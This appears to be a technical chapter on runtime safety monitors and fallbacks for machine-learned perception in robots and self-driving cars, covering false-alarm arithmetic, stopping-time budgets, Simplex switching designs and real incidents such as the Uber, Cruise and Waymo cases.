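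A common remedy is to act only if the monitor flags at least four of the last five frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a monitor that flags each frame with probability *q* would meet this condition with probability

5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The probability of an alarm is about 91% for degraded frames (*q* = 0.893) and about 0.09% for sound frames (*q* = 0.117). About 92% of alarms would then be real, and the monitor would catch slightly more degradation than before.

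However, errors tend to persist across successive video frames, so the real improvement will be smaller. Suppose that a persistent cause, such as a pale wall that looks like fog, produces false alarms in 1% of sound frames, and that the monitor's other false alarms are random. The overall false-alarm rate is still 11.7% per frame, but the four-of-five rule removes only the random errors.

| | One frame | Four of five, independent errors | Four of five, some lasting errors |
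|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation caught | 89.3% | 91% | 91% |
| Sound frames with a false alarm | 11.7% | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| Alarms that are real | 7% | 92% | 46% |

Misses can also persist from frame to frame. If the oracle fails to detect a particular raindrop, it may keep failing until the drop moves, and no rule for combining frames will help.

On real drives, extra frames helped the lidar monitor only a little. When one version was set to catch 95% of failures, using eight frames (covering 3.5 seconds) instead of one cut its false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%.

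### Counting events instead of frames

Measuring errors per event is safer. For the rover, an event could be one dust cloud, lasting from when the detector becomes unreliable until the detector recovers. The monitor catches the event only if it raises the alarm early enough for the rover to respond. Developers can count false alarms per hour of driving, treating consecutive flagged frames as one alarm if they have the same cause.

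This means testing requires more data, because 10,000 frames may contain only three dust clouds. If a monitor catches all 60 separate clouds in a test, developers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of clouds like those. Clouds from the same truck on the same afternoon may be too similar to count separately. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had a similar problem, because their hundreds of test variants came from ten basic tasks. They estimated that one monitor added between 0.03 and 0.14 resets per completed task. When they allowed for the similarity between variants, the upper end of the range doubled to 0.28.

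A monitor can also look better than it is when failed attempts last longer than successful ones. In that study, every failed attempt lasted 220 steps and the successful ones were shorter, so a score based only on elapsed time separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. One of the real monitors scored 0.979 over whole attempts but only 0.637 over the early part of each attempt, when a warning would have been most useful.

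False alarms also add up over a long drive. Even at the 0.09% rate, ten checks a second would produce about 30 false alarms an hour, although some would overlap. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which deals with text from language models, defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of at least one alarm during a whole safe sequence, a definition that also suits a rover's trip.

Some monitors can limit this risk directly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one for systems that rely on a barrier certificate, a function used to show that a controller will keep the system within safe states. The monitor accumulates evidence that a learned certificate no longer holds. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most a chosen limit, such as 5%. Designers can make the threshold stricter at the start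 of an episode to reduce early false alarms, but the monitor then needs more evidence to detect a problem that begins early.

### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, sets a limit called the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that this is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and that the vehicle must detect the fault and react within it. *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation* (2025) divides the time a vehicle takes to handle a fault into detection time and reaction time.

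With a learned component, it can be hard to determine when the interval begins, because a condition such as thickening dust develops gradually, whereas a wire breaks at a definite moment. The end of the interval, when a hazardous event begins, is also uncertain, and *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* criticizes the industry for relying on subjective judgment to identify it.

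Consider a larger and faster rover than the one in the MoDALAS tests. It processes ten frames a second and has these delays:

| Step | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Capture and process the first degraded frame | 0.1 |
| Wait for up to four more frames | 0.4 |
| Choose and load a safer configuration | 0.1 |
| Wait for the brakes to take hold | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.7 |

If the rover travels at speed *v*, has a total delay *t* and brakes at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is

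D = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 5 m/s, with braking at 3 m/s², the vehicle travels 3.5 meters before the brakes take hold and another 4.2 meters while braking, about 7.7 meters in all. At 2.5 m/s it needs only about 2.8 meters. Waiting for the extra frames reduces false alarms but adds 2 meters to the stopping distance at 5 m/s.

Once dust makes the detector unreliable, the rover has to depend on what the detector found in earlier frames, so the detector must have been reliable out to 7.7 meters before the dust arrived. If the last good frame showed a clear path for that distance, the rover can stop within it as long as nobody enters. Each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds half a meter to the distance needed at this speed. If the detector could find people only up to 6 meters away, the rover could hit somebody standing at 7 meters even if the monitor and the brakes worked perfectly. Developers should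 therefore measure recall separately at each distance. Dust and fog hide distant objects first, so the detector may miss people at 7 meters well before its average recall drops far enough to raise an alarm.

Developers can also use the formula to find the highest safe speed for a detector that is reliable out to a distance *D*:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a · t

With a range of 5 meters and the same delay and brakes, the limit is about 3.8 m/s.

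The clear distance must also allow for people's movement. In the 2.4 seconds the rover needs to stop from 5 m/s, a worker walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers about 3.6 meters, so the rover needs a clear distance of more than 11 meters. People's movement matters even for the small MoDALAS rover. With the same delay and braking, it would stop from 0.3 m/s within 23 centimeters, but a worker walking toward it from 0.8 meters away, its normal minimum distance, would reach it in less than half a second, before the brakes took hold.

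The checks have to be frequent enough. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, describe how software can help prove that a system assesses its risk often enough and that it always returns to a lower level of risk within a fixed time.

### When waiting uses up the budget

A delay meant to prevent overreactions to false alarms contributed to the slow response in a fatal crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car operating in automated mode killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The car recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber's engineers had added "action suppression", which held back any planned braking for one second and alerted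 the human operator. They wanted to avoid extreme maneuvers after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The operator began braking after the car had hit the pedestrian.

The one-second wait used up five sixths of the 1.2 seconds available. Ignoring brake delay, a car that slows at 7 m/s² could have lost at least 8.4 m/s in 1.2 seconds, but only about 1.4 m/s in the remaining 0.2. A one-second wait might be reasonable when a possible obstacle is ten seconds away, but when the obstacle is close, the car has to act on weaker evidence. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla also concerns warnings that came immediately before impact.

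One way around this is to make the early response mild. A rover could slow down after one suspicious frame and stop only after four, so it would lose very little time if the first frame was a false alarm. In the robot-arm study, having the same alarms trigger a short recovery movement instead of a full reset cut the added penalty, compared with having no monitor, by a factor of between 3.1 and 13.4. However, on the two main test sets, none of the monitors was clearly better than having no monitor.

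The available time also depends on the response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether the arm could still succeed from saved moments in 66 failed attempts. If the arm simply continued, only 14 attempts had a moment from which its estimated chance of success was at least 50%, and the last such moment typically came at step 44. With the recovery movement as a second option, 34 attempts had such a moment, and the last one typically came at step 64. The monitor in the cost example raised its alarms at step 133 on average, so even a better response would often have come too late.

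Predicting failures in advance could provide more time to respond. Yatbaz and colleagues trained their monitor to predict whether the detector would miss something 1.5 seconds later. Its AUROC was 0.687, almost the same as the 0.692 for the current frame. This does not show that the monitor can warn of failures before they begin, because the detector may already be missing the same road user in the current frame.

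### Preventing rapid switching

A threshold can also make the rover switch back and forth. Suppose it slows down when the predicted loss of recall reaches 5%. In thin dust, the prediction might be 5.2% in one frame, 4.8% in the next and 5.1% in the one after, so the rover would brake and accelerate several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make a ride unpleasant. It could also confuse a worker trying to judge whether the rover is stopping.

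The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. The rover could slow down at a predicted loss of 5% and speed up again only when the loss falls below 3%. Small fluctuations around either value would then cause at most one switch. Hysteresis requires the monitor to output a number, such as an estimate of recall or dust density, because a category alone doesn't show how close the rover is to the limit.

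Engineers can also set a minimum time in a mode. If the rover must stay slow for at least ten seconds, it can't speed up more than six times a minute. This rule should apply only to leaving a safer mode, because a rover that has just returned to normal speed must still be able to stop immediately. The minimum time also prolongs the slowdown after a false alarm. Thirty false alarms an hour, each followed by ten seconds of slow driving, would slow the rover for up to five minutes of every hour.

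Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the safety condition holds again, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS latches briefly, keeping control until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. Other systems need a person to reset them. For a rover in dust, a sensible release condition would be ten seconds of clear images and agreement between the camera and the lidar.

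Some systems can avoid chatter without a minimum time between switches. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes a Simplex design with several backup controllers, ordered by how quickly they return the system to a safe state. The system may move to a faster backup only from a state in which that backup is certified to work. Because the list of backups is finite, so is the number of switches in one recovery. The main controller takes over again only in a region where the system remains stable however often it switches. This works when the danger comes from the machine's own motion and the machine can measure its state. It would not prevent chatter caused by outside disturbances, such as dust repeatedly crossing a rover's camera.

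### Deadlines for controllers that adapt

Latching can cause the opposite problem by denying a capable controller the chance to recover. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports this in a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller adapts to actuator faults, such as an actuator that pushes in the opposite direction from the command. The controller infers the fault from the spacecraft's motion and adjusts its commands, but this takes time, and the spacecraft may look out of control in the meantime. If a safety system switches to a safe hold at that point and stays there, it will prevent a recovery already under way.

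Within the range of faults it was trained on, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of those that changed an actuator's strength. A standard controller that did not account for faults recovered from none of them.

A companion paper, *Conformal Recovery-Deadline Certificates for Runtime Assurance of Adapting Controllers*, presents Shojaei's solution, a recovery-deadline certificate. The safety system accounts for the adaptation and gives the controller a deadline to recover. In the spacecraft simulation, the controller remained autonomous 94.5% of the time, and the safety system still caught cases in which the controller did not recover.

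The deadline comes from split-conformal prediction, which uses held-out test runs in the same way as the conformal monitors that limit false alarms. In its standard form, engineers record the recovery times in *n* test runs and sort them from shortest to longest. To allow a proportion *α* of recoveries to miss the deadline, they choose the recovery time in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and an *α* of 5%, *k* is 95. If the 95th shortest recovery took 12 seconds, the deadline is 12 seconds, and a new recovery will meet it with a probability of at least 95%. Engineers do not need to know how the recovery times are distributed, but the new fault must come from the same mix of faults as the test runs.

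The deadline and its guarantee depend on how runs in which the controller never recovers are counted. If these runs count as infinitely long, a controller that recovers from only 94.4% of faults will generally have no finite deadline at the 95% level. If they are left out, the guarantee covers only faults from which the controller can recover, and it limits how often the safety system raises a false alarm by interrupting a successful recovery.

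The condition about the mix of faults matters for this controller because a retrained version recovered in only 57–67% of cases when faults fell outside the original training range. A deadline based on familiar faults would therefore give little assurance about unfamiliar ones. The guarantee also does not show that waiting is safe. A spacecraft far from any other object may be able to tumble for 12 seconds without harm, but the safety system can't wait that long if a rover is moving toward a worker. Engineers have to calculate separately how long the machine can safely go without intervention, and the safety system must step in before then, even if the recovery deadline has not passed.

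## Choosing what the system does when the component is not trusted

A fallback can rely only on the parts of the machine that still work. If dust blocks the rover's camera, the rover can still brake and its lidar may still measure distances, but the rover can no longer detect people and steer around them. Designers have to identify what each fallback needs and check whether the event that disabled the learned component could also disable the fallback.

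| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep a greater distance | A detector that still works at short range | The detector misses people at any distance, or slow driving is itself a hazard |
| Stop | Brakes, and a place where standing still is safe | The machine blocks others, or cannot stop at all, like an airplane |
| Use another sensor or a simpler algorithm | A sensor that still works in the same conditions | Dust blocks both sensors, or the task depends on what an object is |
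| Switch to a model trained for the condition | A monitor that recognizes the condition, and a model that copes with it | The condition is new, or several conditions occur together |
| Hand over to a person | Somebody alert, with enough time and information | The person reacts too late, or many machines ask at once |

### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down works well in dust and fog because they hide distant objects first. A rover that can see only 3 meters ahead can still drive safely if it can stop within 3 meters. A slower collision also does less harm, since halving the speed cuts the rover's kinetic energy to a quarter. But a thick smear of mud on the lens can hide a worker at 1 meter as well as at 10, and then slowing down would reduce the force of the collision without preventing it.

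Stopping is the usual choice when slowing down is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a backup maneuver should end in a condition the machine can hold indefinitely. Ground vehicles and helicopters can come to rest in a safe place. An airplane has to keep moving, so it might circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft inspecting another can drift around it on a closed orbit without using fuel.

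A fallback also needs a list of situations in which it must not start. Auto GCAS does not pull up during landing or aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt it. A rover might need a rule against stopping behind a reversing truck, but the MoDALAS goal model has no such rule.

### Switching to another model

Langford's Anunnaki framework can keep the rover working by replacing the detector. For each condition that developers expect, they use a method called Enki to find simulated examples that affect the detector in many different ways, and train a separate, hardened detector on those examples. A behavior oracle recognizes the condition during operation, and a program called the model manager can load the matching detector. The original detector stays unchanged, so developers can improve the one for rain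 without retesting the original for clear weather.

The table gives the rover's results as F-scores, which combine precision and recall. The last column is the share of cases in which the oracle correctly predicted the standard detector's behavior category.

| Condition | Standard detector | Hardened detector | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 96.8% | – | – |
| Random changes in color and brightness | 2% | 60.7% | 83% |
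| Random raindrops on the lens | 5% | 87% | 87% |

These are large gains, but neither hardened detector restores normal performance. Langford again sets the limits for a degraded and a compromised detector at 5% and 10%, but here they apply to the F-score. On average, the raindrop detector is at the border between degraded and compromised, and the lighting detector is far into the compromised range. By the framework's standard, the rover should therefore slow down or stop even after it has switched to a hardened detector.

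The rover may also not need to switch detectors at all. If a hardened detector did almost as well as the standard one on ordinary images, the rover could use it all the time and would not depend on the oracle's choices. The rover results do not include that comparison. If the hardened detectors do much worse in clear conditions, switching makes sense, but each wrong choice by the oracle then does more harm.

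The number of detectors can grow quickly because combinations of conditions may need their own. For example, a detector trained for rain and another trained for darkness may both fail on a rainy night. Four conditions need four hardened detectors, and covering every pair could take six more. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues simulated a car that kept a slow fail-safe controller for conditions that none of its learned controllers could handle. A rover that switches detectors needs a similar fallback.

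In the demonstration that Langford describes, the rover was driving in dim light and its detector had missed two of the pedestrians in front of it. The oracle reported degraded performance, and the framework put the rover into manual mode instead of switching detectors. The demonstration shows that the oracle can trigger a response to real darkness, but not that a hardened detector would have found the two pedestrians.

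Retraining can repair the detector after the rover has fallen back on something else. Somebody has to collect and label images of the new condition, train the detector, check that it still works in the old conditions, and then rebuild the oracle. A rover might skip the labeling by learning from its own detections as it drives, but this would be dangerous. If the detector missed a worker, the training data would label that worker as background, and the next version would be more likely to miss them.

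### Handing over to a person

People can deal with situations that the designers never considered, but they need time to understand what is happening. When Anunnaki's fail-safe tactic puts the rover into manual mode, it also emails the user. The email is useful as a record but is a poor way to get help quickly, because the user may not read it for an hour. At 0.3 m/s, the rover covers its normal minimum distance of 0.8 meters in less than three seconds. It therefore has to stop before waiting for anyone to take over.

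A person on board may still respond too late to prevent a crash. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the operator was in the car but began braking only after the impact.

Operators of driverless cars rely on remote workers. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests advice from a remote team, but the remote worker does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This avoids the danger of steering a car over a delayed video link. However, the software still determines whether to follow the advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that a car might reject all of the team's suggestions, and that a power cut could also take down the wireless network that carries the car's requests.

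The car's behavior while it waits is therefore part of the fallback. Under SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe condition by itself, whereas a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car belongs in level 3 if it simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe condition.

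### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex architecture pairs an unverified main controller, which may include a neural network, with a backup controller that may do no more than brake in a straight line. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes. Engineers can sometimes prove that the backup will take over in time.

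The rule has to distinguish states that are merely allowed from states that the machine can recover from. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is allowed, but no controller can prevent the crash. If a car at distance *d* from a wall is moving toward it at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*, it can recover only if

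v² ≤ 2ad

The backup controller has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. Suppose a rover is moving toward a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs 0.67 meters to stop. If the monitor checks the rover's state every 0.1 seconds, switching at 0.67 meters could be too late, because the main controller might accelerate between checks. If it accelerated at 1 m/s², the rover would travel 0.21 meters before the next check, reach 2.1 m/s and then need 0.74 meters to stop. The backup controller should therefore take over at any check where the wall is closer than about 0.94 meters. A real rover would also need an allowance for brake delay.

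For more complicated machines, engineers may not have a simple formula like this. The computer can instead simulate what would happen if the backup controller took over now. The current state *x* is recoverable if

φ(t; x) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B

Here φ(t; x) is the predicted state after *t* seconds under the backup controller, *A* is the set of allowed states, and *B* is a set of states in which the machine can stay safely, such as standing still. The second condition is necessary because a simulation that ended just before a crash would satisfy the first.

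Engineers can also work out the recoverable states in advance and store them as a map. Checking the map is fast, but for complicated machines it usually leaves out many recoverable states. Simulation adapts more easily to changes in the surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future. Hobbs and colleagues describe two views on how much engineers must verify. Some hold that engineers should thoroughly verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switching rule, while others hold that they need not verify the backup controller as long as the computer checks each predicted recovery and the machine can always follow the last one that passed.

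If the map includes unrecoverable states, the machine may crash. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that if the map leaves out recoverable states, the backup controller takes over too early and the machine gets less work done. Their design reduces early takeovers by using several backup controllers, since one may recover from states that another cannot. Auto ACAS, a collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft, similarly evaluates nine escape maneuvers. With several maneuvers available, a system can wait until the last workable one is about to become unavailable, so it interrupts the pilot less often.

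A complete switch can be abrupt, and there are two gentler alternatives. A safety filter changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. It has to solve an optimization problem at every step, which may take too long on a small computer. Blending mixes the two commands and gives the backup more weight as the danger grows:

u = (1 − σ) · u_main + σ · u_backup

Here σ rises from 0 to 1. However, a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the main controller steers left around a pole and the backup controller steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small computers partly because its switching rule is easier to verify. In their design, deciding which controller to use took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most.

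### Two reasons to intervene

MoDALAS intervenes when a component looks unreliable, while Simplex intervenes when the machine is about to reach a state from which it cannot recover. Each can prevent accidents that the other would not.

Monitoring the component is better when the machine's perception of its surroundings may be wrong. Suppose dust hides a worker 4 meters ahead of the rover. A Simplex monitor that gets its distances from the same camera will also fail to detect the worker, but a behavior oracle could detect the dust. It could do so before anyone was in danger, which would leave the rover time to slow down gently.

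Monitoring the machine's state is better when the failure has a cause that nobody anticipated. If an error in the path planner sends the rover toward a wall in clear air, the oracle will correctly report that the detector is working. A Simplex monitor would stop the rover anyway, because it uses only the rover's speed and distance from the wall. It also causes fewer needless stops, since a bad detector doesn't trigger it as long as the rover has enough room. And engineers can prove that it works, provided its measurements and its model of the brakes are accurate.

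The two monitors can work together if the component monitor sends the Simplex monitor the range within which the detector is reliable, and the Simplex monitor ensures that the vehicle can always stop within that range. The faster rover described earlier has a total delay of 0.7 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s². If its detector is reliable out to 12 meters in clear air, the rover can drive at up to 6.6 m/s and still stop for a stationary object. If dust cuts the reliable range to 3 meters, the limit falls to 2.6 m/s, and if the range falls to zero, the rover must stop.

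| | Plenty of room to stop | Almost too little room to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detector looks reliable | Drive normally | Backup controller brakes |
| Detector looks unreliable | Reduce the trusted range and slow down | Backup controller brakes, and the rover stays stopped |

This combination still fails if the oracle misses the dust and the detector misses the worker. To cover that case, the rover needs a way to find obstacles that does not depend on the camera.

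### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a second obstacle detector that contains no learned components. The design was a response to fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In the four crashes the paper lists, the software failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier, or disregarded a pedestrian because it kept changing how it classified the pedestrian.

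The second detector uses Depth Clustering, an algorithm that separates lidar points on the ground from those on obstacles and groups the obstacle points into objects. To avoid a collision, a car only needs to know which space is occupied, so the algorithm doesn't identify the objects, which makes its task much simpler. It processes about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

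Because the algorithm follows fixed geometric rules, engineers can work out what it will detect. It is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. To take some invented values, suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 meters. The algorithm will then find an object half a meter tall from up to 20 meters away, but one only 0.3 meters tall, such as a person lying on the road, from no more than 10. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it can safely travel at 13.8 m/s in the first case and 9.3 m/s in the second. Designers therefore have to decide how small an object the car must be able to stop for, and that decision sets its top speed.

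While the car drives, the safety software compares the obstacles detected by the lidar algorithm with those detected by the neural network. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the software overrides the network and brings the car to a full stop. The response does not depend on why the network missed the obstacle, so the software can respond to failures that no behavior oracle has learned to predict.

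The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is, and it assumes that the lidar works. It applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a worker walking toward the rover unless engineers lower the speed limit to allow for people's movement.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can stop a car unnecessarily. It has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for an object beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two links that let the two parts of the system exchange information to avoid this.

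The first link gives the safety software the positions of lane markings from the neural network. The software brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighboring lane and ignores anything further away. When the main planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety software uses the second link to send it the position of the missed obstacle and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise.

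They tested the first link in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an object present, to imitate a network that had missed the object. Each system drove ten times with the object in its lane and ten times with it in a neighboring lane.

| System | Collisions, object in lane | Routes completed, object in lane | Collisions, object in next lane | Routes completed, object in next lane |
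|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both protected systems prevented every collision. Ten runs alone are weak evidence, since a system that crashed in a quarter of such runs would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of avoiding a crash in all ten. The proof is stronger evidence, and the runs mainly show that the software behaves consistently with it. Adding lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. But the unprotected car was in no danger in that test and completed all ten, so three of the ten drives still ended in a needless or at least overcautious stop.

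With the object in the car's lane, neither protected system completed the route, because each run ended once the car had stopped. The researchers tested the second link in another simulator, nuPlan, where the planner could accept the obstacle's position and change lanes. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, or 74%. The lane change worked only when the planner began it before the car reached the zone where the safety software brakes. Nobody has yet tested both links together, because the network in CARLA cannot accept corrections from outside.

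The proof assumes that objects are stationary, the sensors work and lane detection is correct. All the CARLA runs were in daylight and clear weather, without other traffic. The assumption about lanes is the most debatable. Bansal and colleagues compare it to assuming that the brakes work, because a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway. They also require lane detection and obstacle detection to be independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. But the same network produces both from the same camera and lidar data, so fog could easily disrupt them together.

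Their own formulas show what happens if both fail. Let *f₁* be the probability that a lane error leads to a system failure by itself, *f₂* the probability that a missed obstacle does, and *f₃* the probability that a lane error also disables the safety software. When both errors are present, the probability of failure is

- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex,
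- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with the network alone.

The size of the added risk depends on *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃*, though Bansal and colleagues describe it as marginal. If the values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the three probabilities are 10%, about 51% and 91%. For example, the network might miss a stalled car and also misplace the lane markings, so that the car seems to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would stop, whereas Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle. A monitor for lane detection would help, because when it reported a problem, the safety software could ignore the lanes and go back to braking for everything.

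### A fallback chosen from a wrong reading

A fallback that moves the machine can do harm if the system's assessment of its situation is wrong. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian forward.

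Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how this happened. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying where it was, based on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over, when it should have kept the car still. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this case. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving.

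Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, so the option was reasonable. The mistake was to let it depend on a classification that could be wrong, without first checking that nobody was under or beside the car. After a collision, the car's sensors and its picture of the scene are less reliable. A safer rule would be to stay put without positive evidence that the way is clear, which might come from a nearby sensor or a person looking through the cameras.

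### Many vehicles stopping at once

Staying put can also cause harm, especially when many vehicles do it at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to the remote team to confirm it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

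*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo disclosed to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The other 4% is about 64 stoppages, which is consistent with the county transportation authority (SFCTA) having counted at least 63 retrievals.

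Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city's figures probably leave out other incidents because its staff were busy responding to the power cut.

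Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the individual cars, since asking for help at a dark intersection is sensible if help arrives within seconds. The designers had set up the confirmation requests when the fleet was smaller, and Waymo says the requests had worked in smaller outages.

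Such a system can fail suddenly once requests arrive faster than remote workers can handle them. If 20 workers each deal with one request a minute, cars hardly wait when 15 requests arrive each minute. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The real numbers are unknown because Waymo declined to give the city its ratio of remote workers to cars. Delays may also cause further delays. Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the remote team may have needed to free certain cars before it could help the rest.

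Adding remote workers would help, but reducing the cars' need for them is better. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark intersections without asking for remote help. This makes sense because the same outage affects every car in the area. But it removes a safety check when traffic is most disordered, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars handle dark intersections well without that check.

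The change also covers only one cause. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A flooded street is harder to deal with than a dark traffic light because driving on may be the wrong choice. The car needs to turn back or pull out of the traffic lane while it can still move, and the operator needs enough people to help all the cars that a single storm might stop.

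## Running the monitoring and reconfiguration loop

A fallback helps only if the rover starts it in time and ends it when the danger has passed. MoDALAS does both with a MAPE-K loop, which selects and carries out a stored reconfiguration, or tactic, when the rover violates its goal model. Langford describes how MoDALAS responds to a dust cloud and to sun glare, in enough detail for a reader to follow each message and find some weak points.

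### The rover and its software

The rover, EvoRally, is a one-fifth-scale off-road vehicle, 1.1 meters long and 0.6 meters wide. It has an electric motor, wheel-speed sensors, satellite positioning and an optional lidar. It can estimate distances by comparing the views from two cameras on top. The later Anunnaki framework ran on a different rover, which has a camera and an ultrasonic range finder.

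EvoRally uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that lets separate programs exchange messages. Each program, or node, publishes its messages on named channels, and any other node can subscribe to them. The rover has over 30 nodes and over 200 channels. A monitor is easy to add because a new node can subscribe to the camera images without any change to the object detector. But silence on a channel may mean either that nothing has changed or that the sender has crashed.

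### Preparing the loop before the rover drives

Before the rover drives, developers link the goal model's variables (eleven in Langford's example) to data sources on the rover. A program uses these links to write configuration files for the monitors. Developers also build the behavior oracle, in this case for rain, dust and lens flare.

At this stage, a variable's name in the goal model may not match its name in the recorded data. The printed goal expression checks planner_status, but the variable is listed as planner among the recorded values. The running software may well have used one name throughout. Still, the rover should not be able to start if any variable in its goal model has no data source.

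During the drive, the goal model and the tactics stay fixed in the loop's shared knowledge, while the monitors continually update the record of the rover's state.

### What a tactic contains

A tactic has three parts. The one for a degraded detector, "Reconfigure to Cautious Mode", contains:

- a precondition, which is that the behavior category is 1
- two actions, which set the distance to 1.0 and the speed to 0.2
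- a postcondition, which is that the distance is at least 1.0 and the speed at most 0.2

The tactic's precondition comes from the goal-model obstacle O1 (a degraded detector), and its postcondition comes from G17, the goal that resolves O1. The loop selects this tactic when O1 holds and G17 does not. If several tactics qualify, it selects the one with the highest priority. Developers can set the priorities by hand or let the software adjust them based on how well each tactic has worked.

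The actions do not refer to any particular machine, so developers can reuse a tactic on another robot. A planning step translates them into commands for the specific robot, because turning 15 degrees requires different commands on a wheeled rover and a legged one. On EvoRally, the cautious tactic changes the path planner's minimum distance from obstacles and maximum forward speed.

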